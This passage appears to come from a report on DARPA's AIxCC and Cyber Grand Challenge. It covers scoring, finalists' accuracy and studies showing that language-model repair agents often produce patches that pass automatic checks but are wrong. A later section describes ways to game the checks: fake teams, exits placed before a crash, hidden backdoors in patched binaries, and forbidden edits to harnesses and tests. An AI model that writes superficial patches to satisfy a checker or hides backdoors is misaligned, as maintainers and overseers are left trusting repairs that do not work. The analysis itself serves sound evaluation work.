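A patch that failed the functionality tests was neutral because DARPA expected systems to revise such patches, as programmers do, and a penalty could have punished a system for failing a check it could not run in advance. This had the slightly odd result that a patch that broke the program did not lower the system's accuracy, but a harmless patch that fixed nothing did. A system could keep submitting new versions until one passed the tests, but passing alone earned no points.

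### One challenge, scored

Suppose a system has 12 hours to search a project and makes four submissions:

1. At hour 3 it proves a flaw. Nine hours remain, so the PoV earns 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 1.75 points.
2. At hour 6 it submits a patch that works, for 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) = 4.5 points.
3. It correctly bundles the two, for ½ × (1.75 + 4.5) = 3.125 points.
4. It submits another PoV, which the referee cannot reproduce, for nothing.

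The points add up to 9.375. The PoV, the patch and the bundle are accurate and the last PoV is not, so r = 3/4. The multiplier is 1 − 0.25^4, or about 0.996, and the final score is about 9.34. The false PoV lowers the score by less than 0.04 points.

With three false PoVs instead of one, the system would still score 8.79. With nine, it would score 6.41. With 27, or nine for every accurate submission, it would keep about a third of its points.

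A wrong link lowered the score far more. If the PoV and the patch were both valid but were for different flaws, the bundle would lose 3.125 points instead of gaining them. Only two of the four submissions would then be accurate, and the final score would fall from 9.34 to 2.93.

The formula also made some gambles attractive. Suppose that at hour 9 the same system has a patch for a second flaw that it has never triggered. If the patch works, it earns 3.75 points and raises the final score by about 3.77, because accuracy also improves. If it fails, the score drops by about 0.20. On average, the system therefore gains by submitting any such patch with more than about a 5% chance of working. Each of the next few failures would lower the score by more than this one, so the same odds would not justify a long run of guesses.

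A maintainer would probably be less tolerant of false reports than the competition's scoring rules were. Suppose each submission takes an hour to check and each valid one saves four hours of work. If only a quarter are valid, the maintainer saves no time overall, yet a system with that accuracy kept 68% of its points in the competition. The referee ran every complete submission, but a maintainer who has read several false reports may ignore the next one even if it is true.

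The organisers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, which made the penalty even milder. A system with no valid submissions in a challenge scored zero there however many false claims it sent, and its scores in other challenges did not suffer. The formula therefore did not penalise a system for sending a sound project nothing but false reports, the case that might annoy a maintainer most.

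The leniency is easier to defend for PoVs than for patches. A maintainer who has the harness can run PoVs automatically and look only at those that crash the program, but a person still has to read a patch before adopting it. An irreproducible PoV can also involve a real flaw, because a system could have the right input and name the wrong sanitizer. Strict testing before submission led some systems to discard genuine PoVs that did not crash the program in their own tests.

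### How accurate the finalists were

Zhang and colleagues list the submissions that counted for or against each team, leaving out duplicates. The percentages in brackets are the shares the organisers counted as accurate. The teams appear in order of final rank.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Bundles | Score lost to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 (100%) | 37 (83.8%) | 36 (97.2%) | 0.1% |
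| Trail of Bits | 31 (90.3%) | 24 (79.2%) | 19 (100%) | 0.3% |
| Theori | 55 (61.8%) | 63 (31.7%) | 19 (89.5%) | 7.2% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 35 (80.0%) | 60 (23.3%) | 13 (61.5%) | 8.1% |
| Shellphish | 31 (90.3%) | 11 (100%) | 7 (100%) | 0.1% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 45 (91.1%) | 4 (75.0%) | 4 (100%) | 0.3% |
| Lacrosse | 1 (100%) | 3 (33.3%) | 1 (100%) | 10.7% |

Across all seven teams, 84% of the PoVs were accurate, but only 49% of the patches were. Theori and Fuzzing Brain accounted for 89 of the 103 inaccurate patches, and the other five teams for 14.

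These percentages are scoring outcomes and do not measure whether a patch is semantically correct, that is, whether it removes the flaw without changing the program's intended behaviour. A working patch counted as inaccurate if the organisers scored another of the system's patches instead. An accurate patch had passed the available tests and stopped the known PoVs, but could still be wrong in a way that none of them exposed. Shellphish could have scored 100% even if some of its patches broke something, because failed functionality tests did not count.

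A patch's accuracy also depended on the other teams because, as Trail of Bits pointed out, a rival's PoV could defeat it. The same patch might therefore count as accurate in one contest but inaccurate in another where a rival had found an input that defeated it.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that 16–21% of the patches from high-accuracy systems were semantically incorrect. That range matches the shares of inaccurate patches from Team Atlanta (16.2%) and Trail of Bits (20.8%). Those shares can include patches that worked but did not score, so the scoring figures alone do not support the conclusion.

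A team could also achieve high accuracy by submitting little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Shellphish's perfect record on patches came partly from strict filtering, which included five minutes of fuzzing on each patched program, and partly from the particular challenges it patched. Shellphish had 11 patches in the count, compared with Team Atlanta's 37.

After its main scheduling computer ran out of memory, Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 PoVs, all for the same flaw. Valid duplicates did not affect accuracy, so the table shows one PoV and 100% accuracy for Lacrosse, although a maintainer would have received over a thousand reports of the same problem.

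Bundles were the most accurate kind of submission, with 91 of 99 correct. They earned about a quarter of all the points in the final, and Team Atlanta gained more from bundles (136.2 points) than from PoVs (79.6). The organisers meant them to reward systems for working out how their findings were related, but most systems wrote each patch from a particular PoV and so already knew the link. Of the eight wrong bundles, seven failed because the patch failed, and one paired findings that did not belong together.

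### How the penalty moved Theori to third place

| Team | Score before the penalty | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |

Theori finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the multiplier, Theori would have finished second, 7.0 points ahead. DARPA awarded $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third, so the multiplier cost Theori $1.5 million even though its formula was mild.

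Team Atlanta attributed Theori's low accuracy to writing patches without PoVs, but credited the same approach with three correct patches. Each was worth between 3 and 6 points, so they earned Theori between 9 and 18 points before the penalty. If the approach had caused the whole 16.3-point penalty, the points it earned would have roughly offset the loss.

Theori's inaccurate patches came mostly in bursts, and the accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that another 21 of its inaccurate submissions were PoVs. Theori (2025) describes its system, RoboDuck, as the only one in the contest with a full process for developing PoVs without fuzzing. RoboDuck therefore did not always start from a crash that had already happened, though this need not have led to false reports, since a system can run an input before submitting it.

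Team Atlanta put Theori's overall accuracy at 44.4% and its multiplier at 0.9044, which would mean a loss of nearly 10%, but the actual loss was 7.2%. Applying the formula to overall accuracy gives only a rough estimate because the organisers calculated a separate multiplier for each challenge, so mistakes in one did not reduce the points from another.

### Thirteen supplied reports, five of them false

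The organisers also tested whether the systems could recognise false reports made by others. During the round they sent out 13 reports, eight true and five false, in a standard format used by static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in source code without running it. Each report gave a type of flaw and its supposed location, but no PoV.

A system judged each report "correct" or "incorrect". DARPA told teams to judge only the flaw and location in the report, so a report of a buffer overflow was false if there was none at that location, even if nearby code had other flaws. The system also had to give a written reason, and the referee rejected empty ones, but the score depended only on the verdict. The verdict was therefore the only scored submission that a system could get right by guessing.

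| Team | Main basis for its verdicts | Reports judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | A matching PoV | 8 | 75.0% |
| Trail of Bits | A matching PoV | 1 | 100% |
| Fuzzing Brain | A matching PoV, or else a language model's judgement | 7 | 87.5% |
| Theori | Its own list of suspected flaws | 7 | 62.5% |
| Shellphish | A language model's judgement | 12 | 69.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | A language model's judgement, or a matching PoV if the model was unsure | 13 | 76.9% |
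| Lacrosse | A language model's judgement | 0 | |

Some of the percentages do not fit the number of reports. Fuzzing Brain's seven verdicts cannot be 87.5% accurate, and Zhang and colleagues give its accuracy as 100% elsewhere. The team earned 6.2 points, and each report was worth at most one point, so its final verdicts on all seven must have been right. It may have sent the answer "correct" twice for one report, with the earlier copy counted as an eighth, inaccurate submission. One replaced verdict each would also explain the figures for Theori and Shellphish.

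Teams that relied on PoVs could confirm a true report but could not refute a false one. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain answered only "correct" and left the other reports unanswered. Team Atlanta also wrongly matched PoVs to two of the false reports. Its PoVs in the final were all valid, but a valid PoV shows only that the program has a flaw, not that the report describes that flaw.

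Teams that relied on a language model's judgement could call a report either true or false. They answered more often and made more mistakes. 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 of the 13 reports correctly, and Shellphish judged nine correctly. A system that called every report true would have judged eight correctly, so the models' judgement added little, and 13 reports are too few to measure the difference reliably.

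The scoring still favoured answering, because a wrong verdict lost no points directly and only slightly reduced accuracy. Even a random guess was usually worth submitting. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the most from reports, 9.7 points, while Trail of Bits earned one point from its single right answer. Verdicts hardly affected the result, because they produced only about 3% of all the points in the final.

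### Why a failed search proves little

A system that called a report false because it had found no matching PoV would have risked being wrong, as Trail of Bits's results show. Its system confirmed one true report. Seven of the remaining 12 were also true, so it would have been wrong more often than right if it had called them all false.

How much a failed search says depends on how good the search was. Let p be the chance that a report is true before anyone looks, and d the chance that the system finds a PoV if the flaw is real. If the system finds nothing, the chance that the report is true becomes

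p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d).

Here p was 8/13, or about 62%. Trail of Bits's system proved one of the eight true reports, so d was 1/8, and the chance that a report without a proof was true fell only to 7/12, or 58%. If a system could prove seven of every eight real flaws, that chance would fall to 1/6, or 17%. The lack of a proof would then be useful evidence that a report was false, but a maintainer who dismissed every unproven report would still dismiss one true report for every five false ones.

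The organisers could work out d after the contest because they knew which reports were true, but a maintainer with a new report does not know d. A search may fail because there is no flaw, because the input is hard to construct, or because the system has stopped working. Trail of Bits's system was competitive early on but gained little after the third of the final's seven phases, so a breakdown may explain some of its failed searches.

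Refuting a report requires an argument that covers every possible input. For example, a reader can refute a report that the repaired palindrome detector writes past the end of its buffer by checking the code, which accepts at most 64 bytes at a time into a 64-byte buffer. A system in the final could have put such an argument in its written reason, but the scoring did not distinguish a sound argument from a lucky guess.

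## Patches that passed every automatic check and were still wrong

A referee cannot test a patch on every possible input, so some faulty patches pass. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes every automatic check, whether or not it is correct. People usually find the incorrect ones by reading them.

### Reading the patches that passed

Zhang and colleagues tested how often patches pass every automatic check but are still wrong, using the 63 flaws planted in the AIxCC final. They used two patching agents, programs in which a language model searches code, edits it and tries again if a check fails. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple security-repair agent from Team Atlanta's contest system. Both used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

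For each flaw, the agents received a working PoV and the sanitizer's report, so they did not have to find the flaw themselves. Each agent had three runs per flaw. The researchers built each patched program, replayed the PoV and ran the functionality tests. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that passed.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws attempted | 63 | 63 |
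| Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Flaws with a patch that the reviewers accepted | 33 | 31 |
| Passed the checks but failed the review | 20 (37.7%) | 26 (45.6%) |
| Cost of the language model | $119.53 | $221.69 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the 20 and 26 failures as patches, but the totals add up only if they are flaws (33 + 20 = 53 and 31 + 26 = 57). The researchers combined the three runs, so one acceptable patch was apparently enough to count a flaw as repaired. The error rate for individual patches may therefore be higher, since an agent could have repaired a flaw in one run and failed in the other two. A maintainer who ran an agent once would not get the best of three runs.

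MultiRetrieval had more patches that passed the automatic checks, but reviewers judged slightly more of Claude Code's patches correct. Using the language model cost $341 for both agents together, while the review took two person-weeks.

The agents did best when the sanitizer's report directly identified the mistake. For example, they correctly added missing boundary checks and deleted backdoors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag".

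Some of the study's authors had competed in AIxCC, including members of Team Atlanta, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise it. The study held the two agents to a stricter standard than the finalists, because it took the finalists' results from the competition's scores and did not review those patches again. The finalists patched 43 flaws, and some of those patches might also have failed a close reading.

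### How the wrong patches got through

Zhang and colleagues describe five kinds of error, which overlap. Different patches for one double free in systemd illustrate three of them.

Some patches stopped the crash but left its cause. Several flaws in the PDF library PDFBox made the program loop forever, and the agents often responded by limiting how many times the loop could run. For example, a program might follow links from one part of a document to the next, and an attacker's file might contain links that form a circle. A limit of 1,000 steps ends the loop, but it also cuts short a legitimate document with 1,500 parts. A correct patch would end the loop early only when the program returned to a part it had already visited.

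Replaying the PoV could not distinguish these two repairs, because the program finishes in time with either one. A functionality test with a long enough document would have exposed the limit, but test files tend to be small, and the test writers had no reason to expect a limit.

Other patches blocked only one way of triggering the flaw. An XML file can make the program reading it fetch another file or a web address, which attackers use to reach private data. Preventing this can require several settings, and patches for PDFBox changed some of them but omitted a critical one. In systemd, agents stopped the double free only where the program had crashed, instead of repairing the shared function. PoVs that reached the flaw by another route would have caught both errors, but a replay tests only the routes used by PoVs already found.

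The sanitizer's report could also point an agent to the wrong files. The networking library Mongoose was compiled from one large file assembled from many smaller ones, but markers in the large file caused the report to list the smaller ones. The agents patched the smaller files and left the large one unchanged.

Many patches changed what the program did on ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues name ten flaws with such patches, more than for any other error type, although they list only examples. One flaw is in libavif, which reads and writes AVIF images. Converting an AVIF image for display can involve calculating a pixel's colour partly from its neighbours. One patch stopped the program from reading past the end of a buffer but mishandled the neighbouring pixels, so colours at the edges came out wrong. A functionality test would have had to compare those pixels with a correct image to catch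 this, because the image would still have opened and had the right size.

Another such patch was for commons-compress, a Java library for unpacking archives. An archive can contain a symbolic link that leads outside the folder where the user unpacks it. The library should check where each link leads and leave safe ones unchanged. The patch instead rewrote relative links, such as "the file next to this one", as full paths, such as /home/ana/photos/1.jpg. A rewritten link works until the user moves or renames the folder, so a test that unpacked an archive and opened the linked file could have passed. To catch the error, the test would have had to read the text of the link itself.

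Some patches added new bugs. Deleting one of the two releases in systemd's double free stopped the crash but caused a memory leak, meaning the program never released some of its memory. A long-running program with a leak can use up the computer's memory. The contest's sanitizers could detect leaks, and one of the real flaws the finalists found in Mongoose was a leak. Either no test input reached the leak in the patched systemd, or leak detection was switched off. In shadowsocks-libev, one patch made the program leave a block of code early, so it never reached some of the code that handles encoded text. A test with a settings file that needed that code would have failed.

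The last kind of error came from a lack of domain knowledge. Wireshark decodes network packets, which often contain a field giving their own length. An attacker can put any number in that field, so Wireshark also has to keep track of lengths it has verified. Some patches confused the stated length with the verified one. Fixing another flaw required understanding how Wireshark handles a set of standard memory addresses in a protocol for industrial cameras. A PoV with a suitably false length could expose the first mistake, but building it would require the same knowledge that was missing from the patch.

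### Earlier tools that deleted the problem

Repair tools were producing wrong patches that passed every test long before they used language models. Three early systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, generated altered versions of a program and kept those that passed its tests. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) recounts that reports of their success counted any patch that passed the original tests as correct. Qi and colleagues then examined the patches and found that only a small fraction were correct and that most simply deleted functionality, according to the summary in *PAGENT* (2025).

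Deleting the line that reads the text would also stop the palindrome detector from crashing. Researchers call this overfitting because the patch fits the tests better than it fits the program's purpose.

*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) found the same problem in different programs and with another tool, Nopol. Of 84 patches that passed the tests for real Java bugs, only 11 were correct. The study rated 21 of the 84 as hard to validate or as needing an expert. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports a smaller correct share in a later collection of patches from the tool PraPR, where only 83 of 1,988 plausible patches (4%) were correct. A tool can produce many patches for one bug, so this is not the share of bugs that PraPR repaired.

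The agents in the AIxCC experiment did much better than this, partly because language models can use names, comments and general knowledge of programming to infer what code is for. They also had sanitizer reports, which were stronger evidence that something was wrong. But the tests their patches had to pass were still incomplete.

### Other studies of plausible patches

Three studies from 2026 checked plausible patches for known flaws in C and C++ programs. They used different checks, so their results are not directly comparable.

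In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 209 cases, from 20 projects, in which developers had written new tests alongside their own repairs. They then ran three repair tools on these cases. If a tool's patch stopped the PoV and passed the tests that existed before the repair, the researchers ran the developers' new tests on it.

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's coding agent Codex with their own system, Kumushi, on 178 flaws, using the language model GPT-5.2 for both. A patch had to stop the PoV, pass the tests, and withstand crashing inputs that a fuzzer had found in 12 hours. Three human raters, who did not know which system had written each patch, then judged whether the remaining patches repaired the cause or only a symptom.

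In *CodeMechanic*, Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied 101 flaws in which a program accessed memory outside a buffer. Their collection had no comprehensive functionality tests, so they counted a patch as plausible if it stopped the PoV. They then audited the patches from their own system, also called CodeMechanic, and from two others.

| Study and system | Checks already passed | Plausible patches | Rejected afterwards |
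|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, three tools | PoV and existing tests | Not comparable | Over 40% |
| Wang and colleagues, Codex | PoV, existing tests and fuzzing | 153 | 34 (22%) |
| Wang and colleagues, Kumushi | PoV, existing tests and fuzzing | 152 | 23 (15%) |
| Zheng and colleagues, CodeMechanic | PoV | 51 | 17 (33%) |
| Zheng and colleagues, PatchAgent | PoV | 36 | 13 (36%) |
| Zheng and colleagues, San2Patch | PoV | 45 | 28 (62%) |

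The figures for Codex and Kumushi are low partly because of the extra check. Codex had 174 passing patches before the fuzzer's inputs were tried. Those inputs eliminated 21 and the raters rejected 34, together 32% of the 174. The same calculation gives 26% for Kumushi. Wang and colleagues also asked mainly whether a patch reached the cause of the flaw, so one that did but changed the program's behaviour might not have counted as a failure.

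The automatic checks were poor at comparing systems, as they were with the two agents in the AIxCC experiment. Codex and Kumushi had almost the same number of plausible patches. On the 144 flaws where both had a plausible patch, the raters preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and judged the other 37 pairs equivalent.

#### What a developer's test adds

In one case from Yu and colleagues, a patch passed thousands of tests but still produced the wrong answer. PHP, a programming language for websites, has a function called range that lists the values between two limits. With the number 9.9 and the text "0" as limits, it should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9 in steps of 1, but it crashed.

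The function gave each limit a code for its type and added the two codes. Text has the code 6, so the function treated both limits as text if the total was at least 12. But it gave 9.9 the code 5 and "0" the code 7, which also add up to 12, so it tried to read the number 9.9 as text.

The developers corrected the condition so that the function checks each code separately and handles these limits as numbers. A repair tool instead added a check just before the crash, which stops with an error message if either limit is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests, but the tool's patch fails the developers' new test, which checks that the function returns the ten numbers.

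The PoV could not reveal this difference because it tests only whether the input causes a crash. The new test uses nearly the same input but also checks for the correct result.

However, a developer's test can be too strict. Some tests in *PatchEval* (2025), a collection of real vulnerabilities for evaluating repair tools, depended on how the developers had written their own repair, so they rejected other valid repairs. Its maintainers revised those tests in July 2026. Some of the patches that failed in the study by Yu and colleagues may also have been valid, though the PHP patch was not.

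Passing the developers' tests did not prove that a patch was correct either. Yu and colleagues compared the passing patches with the developers' repairs and found that over 70% were equivalent. If about 60% of plausible patches passed the new tests and about 70% of those were equivalent, roughly 42% of all plausible patches matched the developers' repair.

#### How reliable the reviewers are

People disagree about patches as well. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers independently judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. The developers had not worked on the programs, so they had to infer what the programs were supposed to do.

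In the study by Wang and colleagues, pairs of raters agreed on whether a patch fixed the cause of a bug or only a symptom for 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's. A difference of a few percentage points between two systems could therefore come from the choice of reviewers. Disagreement of this size is unlikely to explain error rates of 30% or 40%, particularly when a reviewer can point to a wrong colour or a missing answer.

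*SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a study by Li and colleagues that found that about 12% of developers' security patches were also defective. About 7% did not fully repair the flaw, and 5% introduced a new one. These rates are well below those for most of the automatic systems, but the comparison is rough because the studies used different flaws and different standards. Because developers' patches can be wrong, they are an imperfect standard for judging automatic ones. Wang and colleagues told their raters to consult the developer's patch only as a reference.

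### Newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and later models are very good at stopping a known crash. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on an existing set of 300 known flaws, and it passed 97.3% of the tasks.

Shen and colleagues doubted that this measured the ability to repair flaws, because the models had probably seen many of the developers' published patches for these flaws in training. On average, about a quarter of each agent's patches were extremely similar to the published ones. The AIxCC organisers had largely avoided this problem by planting new flaws.

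The patches were also often suspiciously close to the crashes. In 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers fixed the bug outside every function in the stack trace. GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the stack trace in 64% of its patches for those tasks, and those patches stopped the PoV.

Shen and colleagues therefore built a harder set of 213 tasks. They chose only flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions in the stack trace. To make remembered patches less useful, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and altered the code around it. They tested 11 agents, including the systems from the top three AIxCC teams, with three successively stricter standards:

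| What a patch had to do | Tasks passed by each of the best three agents |
|---|---|
| Stop the original PoV | Over 97% |
| Also stop related crashing inputs | 75–82% |
| Also behave like the reference repair on ordinary inputs and pass its tests | About half |

Testing the patches against related crashing inputs lowered the success rate by roughly 15 to 22 percentage points, and testing ordinary behaviour lowered it by a further 25 to 32. Changed behaviour was therefore the more common problem, as it seems to have been among the wrong patches in the AIxCC experiment. Across all 11 agents, checking only the PoV inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average, which implies that about 45% of the patches that stopped the PoV failed the stricter checks. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved, and spending more on the language model did not help.

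These tasks were hard by design, so agents should do better on a typical flaw. On the revised version of *PatchEval*, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 193 of 230 vulnerabilities (84%) at the first attempt. The studies tested different flaws and defined success differently, so comparing their results does not show how quickly models are improving. The results do show that a newer model can stop nearly every crash in a set and still write many incorrect patches. Companies have released stronger models since these tests.

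### Can a wrong patch serve as a stopgap?

An imperfect patch might still be useful while developers prepare a proper one. In *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven repair tools for C and C++ on 144 vulnerabilities. They found that plausible patches from tools that reason about a program's logic did not fix the flaws but could help developers fix them.

Zheng and colleagues go further and design CodeMechanic's patches as stopgaps. They argue that automated testing finds flaws faster than developers can repair them, which leaves known flaws open to attack. CodeMechanic works out which buffer the program overran and, just before the dangerous step, inserts a guard that ends the program if the step would reach outside the buffer.

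In the palindrome detector, such a guard would shut the service down when someone sent more than 64 bytes. An attacker could still interrupt the service, but could no longer take control of it by overwriting the return address. This may be a worthwhile trade for a program that restarts quickly, but if the program controls medical equipment, a shutdown could be as harmful as an attack.

The audit partly supports this argument. Of CodeMechanic's 51 plausible patches, 17 were equivalent to the developers' repair, though some added harmless checks. Another 17 blocked the reported access but left other problems that the developers had fixed, which is acceptable for a stopgap. The remaining 17 broke the program's intended function. By its makers' own judgement, the system therefore produced an acceptable stopgap for 34 of the 101 flaws it attempted.

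Some of the guards that failed were too strict. One was supposed to check that position i in a piece of text was within bounds, but it was written as if the text ended just before position i. No position can pass that check, so the guard ended the program every time it ran. It still counted as plausible because the program no longer crashed on the PoV. Even a simple functionality test that reached the guard would have exposed the mistake.

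Other guards were too specific. One compared the end of a buffer with a fixed memory address copied from the test run. A program's memory may be arranged differently the next time it runs, so the guard could stop the PoV during the check but not the same attack on a user's computer. Such a guard is worse than no stopgap, because the maintainer would think the program was protected.

A patch that lets the program continue can cause a different kind of harm. Shen and colleagues describe one for mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments (the values passed to the function), mruby's compiler should pack them into one list. Because of a wrong number in its code, the compiler sometimes left the arguments unpacked when there were exactly 15. The part of mruby that runs the program was written to receive a list, so it treated an ordinary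 value as a list's address and read memory it should not have.

The developers corrected the number in the compiler. An agent instead added a check, at the point where the program had crashed, that the value was a list. This stopped the PoV, but similar code elsewhere could still crash. Also, if the first of the 15 arguments was itself a list, the check passed and mruby used that list's contents as the arguments, so the program continued with the wrong values and gave no warning.

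An operator can see that a program has crashed, but a wrong result can spread into files and other programs before anyone notices. Stopgap patches are therefore easiest to justify when they fail visibly and maintainers know they are temporary. The agents in the AIxCC experiment offered their patches as finished repairs. A maintainer who accepted a patch that blocked only one route to the flaw might close the report, and attackers would see from the published change where to look for another.

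## Outputs made to satisfy the checker instead of fixing the flaw

A system can write a bad patch because it has misunderstood the program, or because a superficial change is enough to pass the referee's tests, and the patch may look the same either way. The patch that makes the palindrome detector reject messages of exactly 128 bytes could have either cause, and a maintainer should reject it in both cases.

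Further testing helps more with honest mistakes than with deliberately hidden faults, because honest mistakes usually show up on some ordinary inputs. If a patch gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs, 1,000 random tests have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing the fault. But if someone writes a patch that misbehaves only when a message begins with eight secret bytes, a million random tests have only about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of triggering the fault.

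Repair tools that keep trying until the tests pass fall somewhere in between. Even without any intent to deceive, retrying favours patches with faults that the tests don't catch.

### Fake teams in the qualifier

Before the Cyber Grand Challenge qualifier, DARPA published four attacks on its own scoring, three of which used fake teams. In one of these, the fake teams submit proofs of vulnerability with a hidden marker that lets the main entrant's binary recognise and reject them without repairing anything.

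Using fake teams to submit marked PoVs would have worked well if DARPA had scored each binary by the share of all PoVs it stopped. Suppose a program has two PoVs from its author and eight from honest rivals, and the entrant's binary stops none of them. If the fake teams add 90 marked PoVs, the binary stops 90 out of 100.

Under DARPA's security formula, that binary still scored zero because it stopped none of the author's PoVs. If it had stopped one of the author's two, it would have scored 1.25, with or without the 90 fakes. A binary earned the half point for resisting rivals only for stopping every rival PoV, so stopping the easy ones could not make up for the eight that got through.

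In another scheme, the fake teams plant flaws in their own replacement binaries and tell the main entrant how to trigger them. DARPA made this worthless by giving credit only for PoVs that worked on the original program. In the remaining scheme, the fake teams submit PoVs only for flaws the main entrant has already repaired. To prevent those PoVs from dominating the security score, DARPA did not add competitors' PoVs to the author's set.

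Under that safeguard, a system that repaired a flaw for which the program's author had supplied no PoV could gain only the half point for resisting rivals. Some programs in the first rehearsal contained flaws of this kind. DARPA changed its procedures, and the ranking for the second rehearsal included no such flaws.

Fake teams could still have helped an entrant somewhat. Each team could submit one PoV per program, so an entrant with five fake teams would have had six chances to break a rival's replacement and take away its half point. But this required PoVs that worked, and producing those was the skill DARPA wanted to test.

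### Ending the program before it crashes

The qualifier defined a flaw by whether the program crashed, which allowed a simpler workaround. Team Shellphish later examined the published replacement binaries and found that at least one qualifying team had made the program exit at the instruction where it would have crashed. This exit did not count as a crash, so the team earned points for security. The functionality tests caught the change only if an ordinary request also reached that instruction.

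Team Shellphish's system used a more selective version, which ended the program only if the instruction was about to access memory without permission. This gave real protection, much like the stopgap guards in CodeMechanic's patches. The contest's operating system started a new copy of a service for each connection, so an early exit ended only the attacker's session. In a service that handles all its users in one running copy, the same patch would let an attacker disconnect everyone.

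Another of the team's tools surrounded buffers with unused memory, sometimes thousands of bytes, so that an overflow landed there and did no harm. The programming mistake remained, and in a program that accepts long messages, a longer attack could have crossed the gap. But the program's authors and rival teams had written their PoVs for the original version and could not adapt them. Team Shellphish says this made obscurity extremely effective in the qualifier.

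### Extra behaviour in the final

In the final, according to Price and colleagues, one team's PoVs scored by proving a flaw, for example by obtaining the secret bytes, and then put the opponent's service into an endless loop. The loop took processor time on the opponent's computer and slowed its other services, which could lower their availability scores.

The organisers limited attempts to ten per round partly to stop teams from flooding one another with traffic, but an endless loop could do damage with far fewer connections. DARPA's framework stopped any service process after 15 seconds, so ten attempts against one service could keep it looping for at most 150 seconds per round.

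Price and colleagues did not measure whether the loops changed any scores. They think the approach had merit, because at least two teams had seriously slowed their own services by accident. The victim would also have had trouble finding the cause, since it could lose points on services that nobody had attacked.

These PoVs were valid, but the referee did not restrict what they did after proving the flaw. AIxCC largely prevented this by accepting only input bytes, which the organisers fed to their own copy of the software.

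Price and colleagues learned from interviews that several finalists had also put backdoors in their replacement binaries. A backdoor is a hidden way into a program for someone who knows a secret. Team Shellphish confirms that its system, Mechanical Phish, put a backdoor in every patched binary it fielded and made the backdoor extremely hard for any other system to use.

Mechanical Phish put a backdoor in its replacement binaries to discourage copying. Opponents received each replacement binary before it went live and could have installed it as their own. Any team that installed one from Mechanical Phish would have given Mechanical Phish a way to attack it. The organisers had expected this tactic, and no team installed a rival's backdoored binary during the final.

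The functionality tests had almost no chance of revealing such a backdoor, because a test generator without the secret is very unlikely to produce it. Opponents' PoVs would not have revealed it either. A replacement binary could therefore repair the original flaw, pass every test and still give its maker control of the service. In the contest, the backdoor was a defence against copying, but it would be a serious breach for a company that installed a patch from an outside supplier.

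Mechanical Phish's binaries also contained decoy flaws and code to obstruct opponents' analysis tools. Another competitor had found that some binaries from the qualifier disrupted its software and asked DARPA for protection in the final. DARPA refused because the participation agreement allowed such effects. Some of Mechanical Phish's binaries later broke the live visualisation at the public event, which did not affect the score.

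### Patches that AIxCC forbade

AIxCC's organisers listed several kinds of patch that might pass the automatic checks without repairing the software. The rules in the table come from DARPA's guide to the final, while the last column is an assessment of what software alone could enforce.

| Forbidden change | What it could fool | Could a machine enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the harness | The PoV test, if the bad input no longer reaches the flaw | Yes, by rejecting changes to harness files |
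| Editing the functionality tests | The tests themselves | Yes, by rejecting changes to test files |
| Changing source code outside the project's target language | The build or a check that depends on that code | Mostly, by checking file types |
| Adding or changing a Java Security Manager, which controls what a program may do | The PoV test, if it blocks the harmful act but leaves the flaw | Mostly, by searching for the relevant code |
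| Removing every call to free | The PoV test for a double free | Only in part |
| Hiding an error from the sanitizer | The sanitizer | Only in part |
| Adding new functionality | Nothing in particular, since no test looks for it | No |

Patches that edited the harness, the tests or code in another language scored nothing and counted against a system's accuracy. These rules are easy to enforce because the referee can check which files a patch changes without analyzing what the patch does. It can also restore its own copies of the harness and tests before building the program.

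The ban on removing every call to `free` is harder to enforce. C programs call `free` to release memory they no longer need. If a patch deletes all the calls, the program cannot release the same memory twice, so the PoV for a double free fails. Short functionality tests will probably still pass, although the program now leaks memory.

An automated check could count the memory-release calls that a patch deletes, but a correct repair may also delete one. The systemd patch that deleted one of two such calls broke the program in the same way as the forbidden patch, though on a smaller scale and perhaps by mistake. To judge such a patch, a reviewer has to work out when the program should release the memory.

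Sanitizers pose a similar problem. DARPA gave the example of a patch that starts a separate process to avoid detection or isolate the flaw. Software can search for code that starts a process, but some programs need to start one for good reasons, and a patch might hide an error in a way the search does not cover.

New functionality is the hardest to detect because nobody can write a test for everything a patch should not do. DARPA therefore reserved the right to audit submissions after the round, manually if necessary, and listed hidden errors and malicious additions among the grounds for disqualification. Such audits were more practical in AIxCC because a reviewer could read the few lines that a diff changed, whereas a Cyber Grand Challenge system might have rewritten an entire binary.

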